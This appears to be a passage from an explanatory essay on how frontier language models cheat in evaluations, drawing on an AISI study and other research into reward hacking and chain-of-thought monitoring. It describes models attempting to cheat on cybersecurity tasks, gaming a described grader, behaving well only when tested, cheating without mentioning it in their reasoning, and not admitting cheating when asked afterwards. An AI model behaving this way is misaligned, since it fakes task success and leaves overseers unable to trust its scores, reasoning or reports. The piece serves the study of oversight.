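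The rates also don't simply rise with capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and has the lowest rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend either when it tested models on cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. Every model attempted to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

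If better knowledge of consequences always led to more gaming, the strongest models should be near the top of these rankings. But greater ability could also hide this effect, because a model that can do a task properly has less need to cheat. A model with a low rate might also behave well only when tested. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may do well on alignment tests because it believes the grader wants honesty, but behave differently when nobody is grading it.

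### Written reasoning as a partly readable plan

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, which people can inspect before the model acts. It can include a plan, a prediction of the plan's result and a mention of how someone will score it. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4, so anyone reading its reasoning could have seen why it gave that answer.

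AISI found, however, that models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating, because it sets how much to write at each step. In other cases, which a monitor could catch, the chain of thought discussed whether an action would be cheating and the model took it anyway.

Asking the models afterwards was not reliable either. They did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

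Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned exploitable features of a task more often in their reasoning after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models had started to consider these features or had only started to write about them. Outsiders also often see only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning, or none of it.

A preview of a planner's predictions shows at least part of what determined the planner's choice, even if the prediction is wrong, whereas a language model's written reasoning may describe the world accurately and still leave out what determined its action. If a cleaning robot controlled by a language model wrote "I will tidy the shelf beside the camera" and then hung a cloth over the lens, its owner would have learned little from the text.

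Bush and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to test whether a model's written reasoning guides its actions. Researchers could change the plan in the text and see whether the action changes to match. If the action stayed the same, the text would be a poor basis for approving it. A matching change would show that the text affects the action, though the text could still leave out other influences.

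For now, AISI reviews runs by hand and uses another language model to check both what a model writes and what it does. Checking actions can catch cheating that the model never mentions in its text, although often only after the model has acted. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitoring model may miss some cases.
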